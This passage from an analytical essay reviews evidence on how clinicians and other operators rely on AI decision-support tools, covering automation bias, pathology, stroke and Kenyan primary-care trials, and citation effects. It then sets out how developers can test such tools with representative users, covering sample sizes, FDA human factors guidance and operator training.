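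These figures probably overstate the danger in practice. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers. People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians did about equally badly with the same wrong advice whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert.

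A tool can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included many more AI errors than usual.

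Developers often propose explanations as a remedy, reasoning that a clinician who sees why a model reached its answer can judge whether to believe it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised vignette study. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, the study found that advice from a systematically biased model made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Such an explanation helps only if the clinician can recognise that the model relied on the wrong thing, which takes much of the skill the explanation was supposed to replace. Bokov and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

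### Large gains when the tool is usually right

The evidence on the other side includes a trial with far more readings than any of these experiments. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a crossover trial, in which every participant works both with and without the tool. Eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases from tissue images in two rounds, separated by a four-week break. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the tool and 91.7% with it. Pathologists with less than five years of specialist experience gained 12.5 percentage points, and their senior colleagues gained 4.4. With the tool, the typical reading took 76 seconds instead of 95.

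The trial produced 5,264 pairs of readings, each pair by one pathologist reading the same case with and without the tool. In 477 pairs (9.1%), the pathologist was wrong without the tool and right with it. The reverse happened in 32 pairs (0.6%). If automation bias had done as much damage here as in the mammogram experiment, many more readings should have changed from right to wrong.

It was small mainly because the tool was rarely wrong. The tool showed a wrong answer in 120 readings (2.3%). The pathologists still reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those, a catch rate of about 22%, and in 93 their diagnosis matched the tool's error. They might have made many of these mistakes anyway, since in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the tool. The catch rate is also less certain than the 120 readings suggest, because if all eight pathologists saw the same output for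 each case, the errors came from only 15 cases.

A low catch rate would matter more on tasks where the tool makes more errors. In a separate test on patients at the same hospital, the tool wrongly predicted spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients whose cancer had not spread there. Pathologists who caught 22% of those errors would miss the other 74.

The pathologists also lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. The tool was right in 97.7% of the readings and the pathologists were right in 91.7%, so they would have been more accurate on these cases if they had always accepted its diagnosis. In roughly 350 readings, they gave a wrong diagnosis even though the tool had shown them the right one.

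Medical students using a model did better than the model alone in one trial. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 German students three vignettes about diseases of the joints and immune system. Students with OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students who had only other resources such as Google. GPT-4o's first suggestion was correct in 71.6% of cases.

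The extra accuracy came from the first vignette, which described a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. None of the students without the model identified it, compared with 85.3% of those with it. The second vignette described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, a common disease that most students recognised. The model gave the correct diagnosis in only six of 34 sessions, and usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease, instead. Even so, 18 students finished with the correct diagnosis, so at least 12 of the 28 who received a wrong suggestion rejected it.

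The second vignette also shows automation bias. Among students with access to the model, 73.5% had the right diagnosis before consulting it and 52.9% had it afterwards. Two students kept the right answer by asking the model about the age limit for the childhood disease, a check that required knowing the limit existed. More confident students were more often correct before using the model, but afterwards confidence did not predict accuracy.

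*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied stroke treatment, where a doctor must quickly decide whether to dissolve a clot with drugs, remove it or do neither. Twelve Chinese physicians judged real patients' cases from written records, some with recommendations from a language-model system. With the recommendations, the share of correct treatment decisions rose from 73.1% to 88.6%.

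| Physicians | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, not stroke specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Senior, not stroke specialists | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| Junior stroke specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The experts' gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Senior doctors from other fields gained about as much as junior stroke specialists, so the system seems to have made up for a lack of stroke knowledge as well as a lack of general experience. These doctors gained even though about one in nine of the system's outputs in the earlier tests contained invented content. But the physicians worked from tidy records rather than at a bedside, and the researchers had excluded patients with incomplete information, whereas emergency doctors often have to decide before the information is complete.

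In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three diagnoses in 75% of simulated consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without one.

### Results across many trials

According to Bokov and colleagues, two meta-analyses published in 2026, each pooling the results of many studies, found that on average clinicians assisted by language models outperform unassisted clinicians on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. Both warned of publication bias, the tendency of researchers to publish successful trials more readily than disappointing ones. In *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) reviewed models that read images as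 well as text. They too found that physicians were more accurate with assistance, but the evidence on how the models performed alone was conflicting.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language of AI, describes an older review by Vaccaro and colleagues that also included studies outside medicine. The review compared people alone, AI alone and the two together in 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, especially in decision-making tasks.

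Most of the trials above fit that pattern. The rows in this table use different scoring methods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Trial | Clinicians without the tool | Clinicians with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, lung cancer plans | 53.4 | 66.3 | About 85 |
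| Guo and colleagues, pathology | 83.2% | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| Roemer and colleagues, rheumatology students | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |

In every row, a person had already prepared the tool's input, so the last column does not show that hospitals should remove the clinician. For the diagnosis trial, for example, clinicians had condensed real patients' cases into vignettes and chosen which symptoms to mention.

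### From vignettes to patients

The strongest results with real patients come from screening, where the software marks something for a clinician to inspect. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readers. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds did not increase, as they might have if readers were missing more of them. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, software that flagged growths in real time raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Neither trial measured deaths from cancer.

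Penda Health runs general practice clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of medical training and a supervised internship. The officer makes each decision first, and then a tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to look for errors in the officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one is optional to read, and a red alert appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the decision or leave it.

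*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinical officers with and without the tool AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

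Penda tracked how often a visit was "left in red", meaning the tool's last check in at least one category still produced a red alert. For comparison, the tool also ran for officers who could not see its output. At first, 35–40% of visits were left in red, whether or not officers could see the alerts.

This was partly because the software was often slow and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when an alert was of little use. Penda made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts. It coached officers to write notes during the visit, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool and showed each officer how their rate compared with others'. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

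The benefit grew over the same period. In the first month, officers with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the others, which could have been chance. In the main period they made 12.7% fewer. The underlying model stayed the same, so this is good evidence that how a clinic introduces a tool affects its value, but it does not separate the effect of the coaching from that of faster software. The coaching also did not work for everyone. Among the officers who ignored the most alerts, the rate rose again towards the end.

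The left-in-red rate could also fall without any change in treatment, because the tool checks only the notes and an officer can clear an alert by writing more. The physicians who rated the visits also saw only the notes, so finding out whether patients benefited required following the patients.

### The Kenyan trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns groups instead of individuals. The researchers randomly gave 52 of Penda's clinical officers access to AI Consult and 51 no access. They enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between April and July 2025 and followed each patient for 14 days.

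Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large short-term benefit is therefore unlikely based on this trial, but a small one is possible.

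Experts again rated the notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, more highly when officers had the tool. That finding is the headline of *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial. But officers with AI Consult were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition.

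The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%.

| What the officer did after a red alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed part of it | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The experts judged the officer's response clinically justified in only 28.4% of cases. Most of the lost value came from good advice that people did not fully use, as in the pathology trial. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to observe it under routine conditions. They suggest that uneven use may have hidden some of its effect.

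Fuller use of the tool might still have changed little in two weeks. About 98% of patients in each group recovered without a treatment failure, so there were few failures to prevent. Some benefits would also take longer to appear. Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose chest made a whooshing sound, a sign of a possible heart defect. She said she would have missed the problem without the tool's help, and a specialist confirmed the defect. If she had sent the child home, the defect might not have caused any trouble within 14 days. Catching it also depended on her own skill, because AI Consult reads notes and cannot listen to a chest.

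### Poor photographs in Thai clinics

An early study of Google's eye-screening software shows what can happen when the input is poor. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. After it had performed about as well as specialists on test images, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using it in eleven clinics in Thailand.

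Many nurses took the photographs in rooms that were too bright for a clear picture. The software rejected about a fifth of the images as unfit to grade, including some in which a nurse could see that the eye looked healthy. After a rejection, the clinic had to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work.

Rejecting poor images was a sensible way to reduce the risk of wrong results, but it left some patients with no result. The benchmark had not revealed this problem because its images were good. Training could solve only part of the problem, since a nurse who knows that the room should be dark may not be able to darken it.

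### When a tool makes up for missing skill

People who use a tool can end up right by accepting a right output or by correcting a wrong one. If everyone who catches an error also finds the right answer:

**assisted accuracy = (tool accuracy × share of right outputs accepted) + (tool error rate × catch rate)**

Suppose a novice working alone is right in 60% of cases and an expert in 85%. Both accept 95% of the tool's correct outputs, but the novice catches 20% of its errors and the expert catches 50%.

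| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 60% | 85% |
| With a tool that is right in 90% of cases | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| With a tool that is right in 50% of cases | 57.5% | 72.5% |

The good tool almost removes the gap between the novice and the expert, while the bad one makes both perform worse than they did alone. With these invented numbers, the novice benefits from any tool that is right in more than about 53% of cases, but the expert needs one that is right in more than 78%. This is why less experienced doctors can gain the most from a tool, as in the pathology and stroke studies, and also be the most easily misled, as in the mammogram experiment.

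The tool's accuracy in the field also depends partly on the novice's input. In the trials where beginners gained most, someone else prepared or controlled that input. The pathologists received scanned slides, and the stroke physicians received complete records. The rheumatology students had to use the researchers' prompt and enter it again if they left anything out. These trials show that a tool can supply knowledge its user lacks, but not that the same user could have photographed the eye, examined the infant or chosen which facts to type in. A developer who expects a tool to help unskilled users therefore has to ask who will prepare its inputs.

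The form of the output may matter too. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in screening because a clinician can quickly inspect a marked spot, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes almost as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, and the pathology trial is some evidence against it, because its tool showed a predicted diagnosis and the pathologists still improved.

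Skill can also change after people start using a tool. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures done without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. If it does reflect a loss of skill, the catch rate a developer measures at launch may overstate the rate a few months later.

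## Testing the tool with the people who will use it

A developer can find out before release how people handle its tool's mistakes. In a representative-user test, people similar to the eventual operators use the tool on realistic tasks, and the developer scores their final decisions. The test measures the catch rate and shows whether operators can get a good answer from a tool that is capable of giving one.

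### Why a benchmark cannot replace it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 UK adults had to decide what to do about a set of symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose the care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

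When the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one in about 66–73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants then included one in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one.

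The drop from 94.9% to about 70% came largely from poor input. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but the first participant also lacked input skill, since a person without medical training may not know that the suddenness matters.

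The further drop to below 34.5% came from how participants used the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as right if any listed condition was relevant and so favoured longer lists. The choice of health service allows a fairer comparison because each response gave a single answer. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without a model.

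Bean and colleagues also checked whether the models' scores on exam questions would have predicted these results. They used 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly.

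The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. A language model told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge may still mention the symptoms that matter. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than people did, and their choices varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right health service or all ten chose a wrong one.

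The researchers collected this trial's data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial listing, describes a follow-up in Lahore with 220 people and an interface that asks about symptoms before it gives advice. That trial also uses GPT-4o and will not finish until July 2027.

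*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested newer models, reports that novices with access to several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight biology benchmarks, but often did worse than the models alone. Lay users may therefore gain more from today's models than Bean and colleagues' participants did, but a gap remains between what a model can do and what its users achieve with it.

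### Setting up the test

The developer first has to decide whom to test. For the heart-reading software described earlier, the intended operator might be a family doctor who reads several electrocardiograms a week. The least skilled plausible operator might be a nurse who started last month at a clinic with no cardiologist. The developer should test both groups and report their results separately. Otherwise the average can look acceptable even if the least experienced operators do badly, as could have happened in the mammogram experiment.

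If someone else will act on the output, the test should include that person too. The nurse can write a note for a doctor who never sees the trace, and the developer can score what the doctor does next. A test of only the person at the screen would have missed most of what went wrong in the American arrests.

The test tasks should include preparing the input. If the researchers supply a clean recording, they don't test how users place the electrodes or deal with a shivering patient. The choice of cases also matters. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* compared language models on two sets of cases in triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). The models were right in 67.6% of the cases chosen to represent what real users ask about and 57.8% of traditional test cases. The higher average hid a weakness in cases that needed only self-care,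 where the models were right about 6% of the time in the representative set, compared with 19% in the traditional one.

Even the wording of a test case can change the result. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji describes a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined that finding with six leading models. With more naturally phrased cases, the models tended to underestimate urgency when the description was sparse and overestimate it when the description included objective signs. Developers should therefore write test cases the way their users would describe them.

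The test must include some wrong outputs to show whether people catch errors. Real mistakes from earlier testing are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. The heart-reading test could include a shivering patient's trace labelled "atrial fibrillation" and a dangerous rhythm labelled "normal". Participants should know that the tool can be wrong, as they would at work, but not which outputs are wrong. The cases must be simulated or already resolved, so that a planted error cannot affect a patient's care.

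Participants in one group answer alone, see the tool's output and then answer again. Without the first answer, the developer cannot tell whether the tool caused a mistake or the participant would have made it anyway. But people who have just committed to an answer may examine the tool's advice more critically than they would at work, where they often see the advice first. A second group should therefore see the output from the start, and a third should work without the tool.

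The developer then scores each participant's final decision, such as whether to prescribe a blood thinner, against answers that experts agreed on beforehand. Participants' satisfaction with the tool is a poor substitute for this score, because people can be pleased with advice that misleads them. The full record of each session is also worth keeping. Bean and colleagues released their participants' 1,800 conversations with the models, and *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reused twelve of them to study how well the chatbots communicated.

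Finally, the developer has to set a pass mark before it sees any results, because a company with a launch date can find reasons to accept almost any result afterwards. The developer can calculate the mark from the formula for harmful errors. If the software is wrong in 5% of uses and the developer will accept two harmful errors per 100 uses, operators must catch at least 60% of the software's errors. They would then miss at most 40%, and 5% × 40% = 2%.

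If the results are independent, operators need to catch about 70 of 100 planted errors before the developer can be reasonably confident that their true catch rate is above 60%. Exactly 60 catches would not be enough, because the true rate could easily be lower. The least skilled group should meet the 70-catch mark on its own scores. The developer should also require that people decide better with the tool than without it.

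### Scoring reliance on the tool

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw an AI tool's answer. Their tool, CORA, searches medical guidelines and textbooks and answers questions with citations to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question without CORA, then saw its answer and sources and rated whether each source supported the answer. They could then change their own answer. The researchers relied on the mistakes CORA made by itself and did not plant any errors.

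The physicians were right in 70.8% of decisions at first and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answer. To show how their accuracy rose, the counts below group the decisions by whether the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were right. Some counts come directly from the study, and the rest follow by subtraction.

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
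| Physician right, CORA right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

Chanda and colleagues use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues developed. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the tool's answer when they were first wrong and the tool was right, which happened in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were first right and the tool was wrong, which happened in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Ideally both would be 100%, but someone who accepted every answer from the tool would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

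The same counts give two points of comparison, both calculated here and not reported in the study. CORA alone was right in 473 + 171 = 644 decisions, or 87.5%. With ideal reliance, each physician would have ended with the right answer whenever either the physician or CORA had it, giving 692 right decisions, or 94.0%. Nobody could reach this ceiling without knowing who was right each time.

The physicians fell 84 decisions short of the ceiling. In 61 of these they rejected good advice, in 17 they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one, and in six they abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. The 61 rejections lowered accuracy the most, but those physicians would have been wrong without the tool too. In the other 23, the patient would have been better off if the physician had never seen CORA's answer. Developers should report these two kinds of failure separately, because average accuracy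 can rise even when the tool leads to new harm.

Relative self-reliance also differs from the catch rate. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of about 34%. Relative self-reliance was higher, at 64.6%, because it leaves out the 44 decisions in which the physician was also wrong. A developer needs the catch rate to estimate how many of its tool's errors will get through, and relative self-reliance to find out whether the tool leads people to abandon right answers.

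### When a citation makes an error convincing

Developers often add citations so users can check an answer. In the CORA study, physicians relied on the tool very differently depending on whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer.

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
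| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations that appeared to support an answer made physicians more willing to accept good advice and much less able to resist bad advice. Trusting the citations was reasonable on average, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

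The evidence for the harmful effect is weak. It rests on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations. Physicians also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. In that case, the apparent support would be partly a result of their trust rather than its cause. A developer could test this with its own tool by showing some participants a wrong answer with a plausible citation and others the same answer without one.

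### Human factors testing and the number of users

Makers of medical devices already test their products with users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the final stage human factors validation. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers identify the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm and watch representative users perform them in realistic simulated conditions. The usual minimum is 15 people from each distinct group of users, so a device for nurses and cardiologists would need at least 30. The manufacturer then investigates why each mistake happened and whether a change to the device could prevent it.

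The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers have not always known when the FDA expects such a test. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) reports that this was especially unclear for 510(k) submissions, the route for devices similar to one already on the market. In May 2026 the agency published final guidance on what manufacturers should submit. RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples clarity in human factors guidance* describes a new decision point on whether to include validation test data. The decision takes into account the interface's complexity, its history in the intended use and whether existing safeguards are adequate.

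An AI tool could do well on those criteria and still mislead its users. A screen that displays "atrial fibrillation" is simple and familiar, and a nurse can operate it perfectly while believing a wrong result. Human factors validation will reveal this problem only if the test includes some wrong outputs.

How much can 15 people reveal? If a share p of users would make a certain mistake, and n people take the test:

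**chance of seeing the mistake at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Share of users who make the mistake | Chance that 15 users reveal it | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

A test with 15 users is enough to find a button that trips up one person in five, but almost half the time it will miss a mistake that one person in twenty makes. If all 15 users finish without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%.

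To show that a failure is rare, the developer needs many more trials. If no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 trials without a failure, that limit is about 1%.

The trials also have to be independent, but 20 trials by each of 15 people are not, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. Each extra trial by the same person therefore adds less information than a trial by someone new. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between results from the same person. With 20 trials each and a modest r of 0.1, the 300 trials give only as much information as about 103 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3%.

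Measuring reliance also takes a large sample, because only some of the decisions count toward the measure. The CORA study produced 736 decisions, but the physician was initially right and the tool wrong in only 48 of them, and the plausible range for relative self-reliance ran from 51% to 78%. At that rate, a developer would need about 190 physicians answering 16 questions each to get 200 such decisions. It would need about 100 physicians if it planted errors in four of the 16 questions and physicians were initially right on about half of those four.

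### How a test can mislead

A developer can follow all these steps and still get better results than the tool will produce in practice, because the volunteers may be more skilled than the tool's usual users. Of the 43 physicians in the CORA study who had finished their specialist training, 33 had at least four years of experience after it. In the rheumatology trial by Roemer and colleagues, 65 of the 68 students had used language models before. A nurse who has never used a language model will probably not volunteer for such a study.

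Rules meant to protect the quality of the data can make this worse. Syfrah (2025), a trial directory, lists a study of 6,360 adults in China who diagnosed illnesses from short descriptions with the help of a chatbot or a search engine. The researchers accepted only people with a good record in online surveys and excluded anyone in the chatbot group who finished in less than six minutes. The time limit removes people who click through without reading, but it also removes hurried users, who are the most likely to accept a wrong answer and are common among users of real chatbots.

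Online recruitment can also lead a test to overestimate a tool's risk. For *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), researchers recruited people who reported having medical training or clinical experience and paid them about $12 an hour. Few practising doctors would work for that. If some participants exaggerated their training, the test would make the tool look more dangerous in doctors' hands than it is. A developer needs to check participants' qualifications before it can say which users the results apply to.

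Most tests also remove the pressure of work. Bean and colleagues note that their participants did not feel the urgency and stress of someone with life-threatening symptoms. In the CORA study, physicians had to rate every source before the website let them continue, and the relevant sentences were already highlighted. A busy physician may not open the sources at all. A more realistic test would limit the time for each case, interrupt the participants and put some of the planted errors near the end of a long session. The developer can then compare the catch rate with that from a calm session to see how much pressure affects it.

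The error rate is harder to set. If a third of the outputs are wrong, as in the mammogram experiment, participants may become suspicious and catch errors they would miss at work. If only 1% are wrong, a participant may have to do a hundred cases to see one error. A reasonable compromise is to start with enough correct outputs for participants to begin trusting the tool, then spread a few errors over several sessions. The developer can use the measured catch rate and the error rate it expects in the field to estimate how many errors users will miss. The measured catch rate will probably still be too high, because errors will be rarer in the field and rare errors are harder to catch.

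The tool's own error rate can be misleading too. The CORA study used only the questions that the system classified as having enough evidence, fewer than half of those available. Clinicians will also ask questions for which the system finds too little evidence, so a developer should include these in its test unless the released tool will refuse to answer them.

### Can tests keep up with new models?

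Developers update their models every few months, so the results of a year-long test describe an outdated version. Bean and colleagues' trial appeared about 16 months after they finished collecting the data, and by then the models in the trial had been replaced.

Most of that delay came after the test. The researchers collected 2,400 responses in less than eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total for the 1,298 people in the results. Chanda and colleagues registered their plan on 6 June 2026 and released their results in August. Each physician's session took 20 to 30 minutes. A developer that tests its own tool can act on the results without waiting for a journal.

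Physical tasks take longer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the results were published months after the models were released. Specialists are also harder to recruit than members of the public. But much of the work is preparation, and the developer can reuse the scoring rules, the pool of participants and many of the cases for the next model. It should recruit some new people each time, because returning participants may remember where the errors were.

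Simulated users can help to decide which versions of a tool are worth testing with people. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) proposes them as a cheap step before expensive human studies. In its test, language models and resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The residents reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%. Such a test can expose a model that asks poor questions, but it cannot show that real users will do well, since Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did much better than people using the same models.

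A developer does not need to repeat the full test after every update. A correction to one drug dose may need only a benchmark. But a new model, a redesigned screen or a new group of customers can change how people use the tool, so each calls for a new test with users. A more accurate model still needs this test, because the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment checked less carefully when they had the better algorithm. If the developer cannot finish the test in time, it can delay the update or release it first to the kinds of operators it has already tested.

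## Whether training operators works

Training is the obvious remedy when operators do badly in a test. Fargo's police chief blamed poor training after Angela Lipps's arrest, and the officer who arrested Jason Killinger said a training session had changed what he would do. But a course reduces harm only if operators take it and then make better decisions.

### How much training operators get

Seven US federal law enforcement agencies began using outside face-search services without requiring staff to have training in face recognition, according to *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The six agencies with usable records ran about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, about 60,000 of them with no training requirement in place. Some of the staff may have taken an optional course, so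 those 60,000 searches were not necessarily all run by untrained people.

GAO compared the FBI's training records with a list of users. Of the 196 staff who had used Clearview AI, a service that searches more than 30 billion photos from public websites, only 10 had completed training in face recognition. FBI officials had told the bureau's AI Ethics Council that staff in one unit had to take training, and the council approved the unit's use of Clearview partly for that reason. But the FBI only recommended its 24-hour course.

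Even when training was compulsory, some staff ran searches before completing it. Homeland Security Investigations made two courses compulsory in 2021, totaling about four and a half hours. Over roughly the next year, 15 of its 106 Clearview users ran searches before completing them. Those 15 ran 569 searches, or 21% of the total. At three other agencies, headquarters did not know that staff were using face search, because the staff had free trial accounts. The company that issued the accounts was better placed to notice their use.

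GAO has since closed all its recommendations on training, and the three still open concern privacy. The FBI has required training since December 2023, and Homeland Security Investigations now gives Clearview accounts only to trained staff. The closures show that the agencies adopted rules, but not whether anyone now reads a candidate list more accurately.

Many doctors also use AI with little preparation. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of US physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice, and 27% had received no training in AI from any source. Among those with some training, 11% said they had received "a lot", which is about 8% of all respondents. Most wanted more training, but only 14% wanted AI companies to provide it, which could be a problem for a developer that plans to train its own customers.

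### Two trials in Lahore

Two randomised trials led from Lahore, Pakistan, show how physicians use a language model after a fairly long course. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), led *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, since published in *Nature Health*. The participants, 60 licensed physicians, first completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI tools and recognise their mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with GPT-4o and conventional resources, or with conventional resources alone. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

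Among the 58 physicians who completed the trial, those who used the model scored an average of 71.4%, and those who didn't scored 42.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But the physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi said in the university's announcement that these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed.

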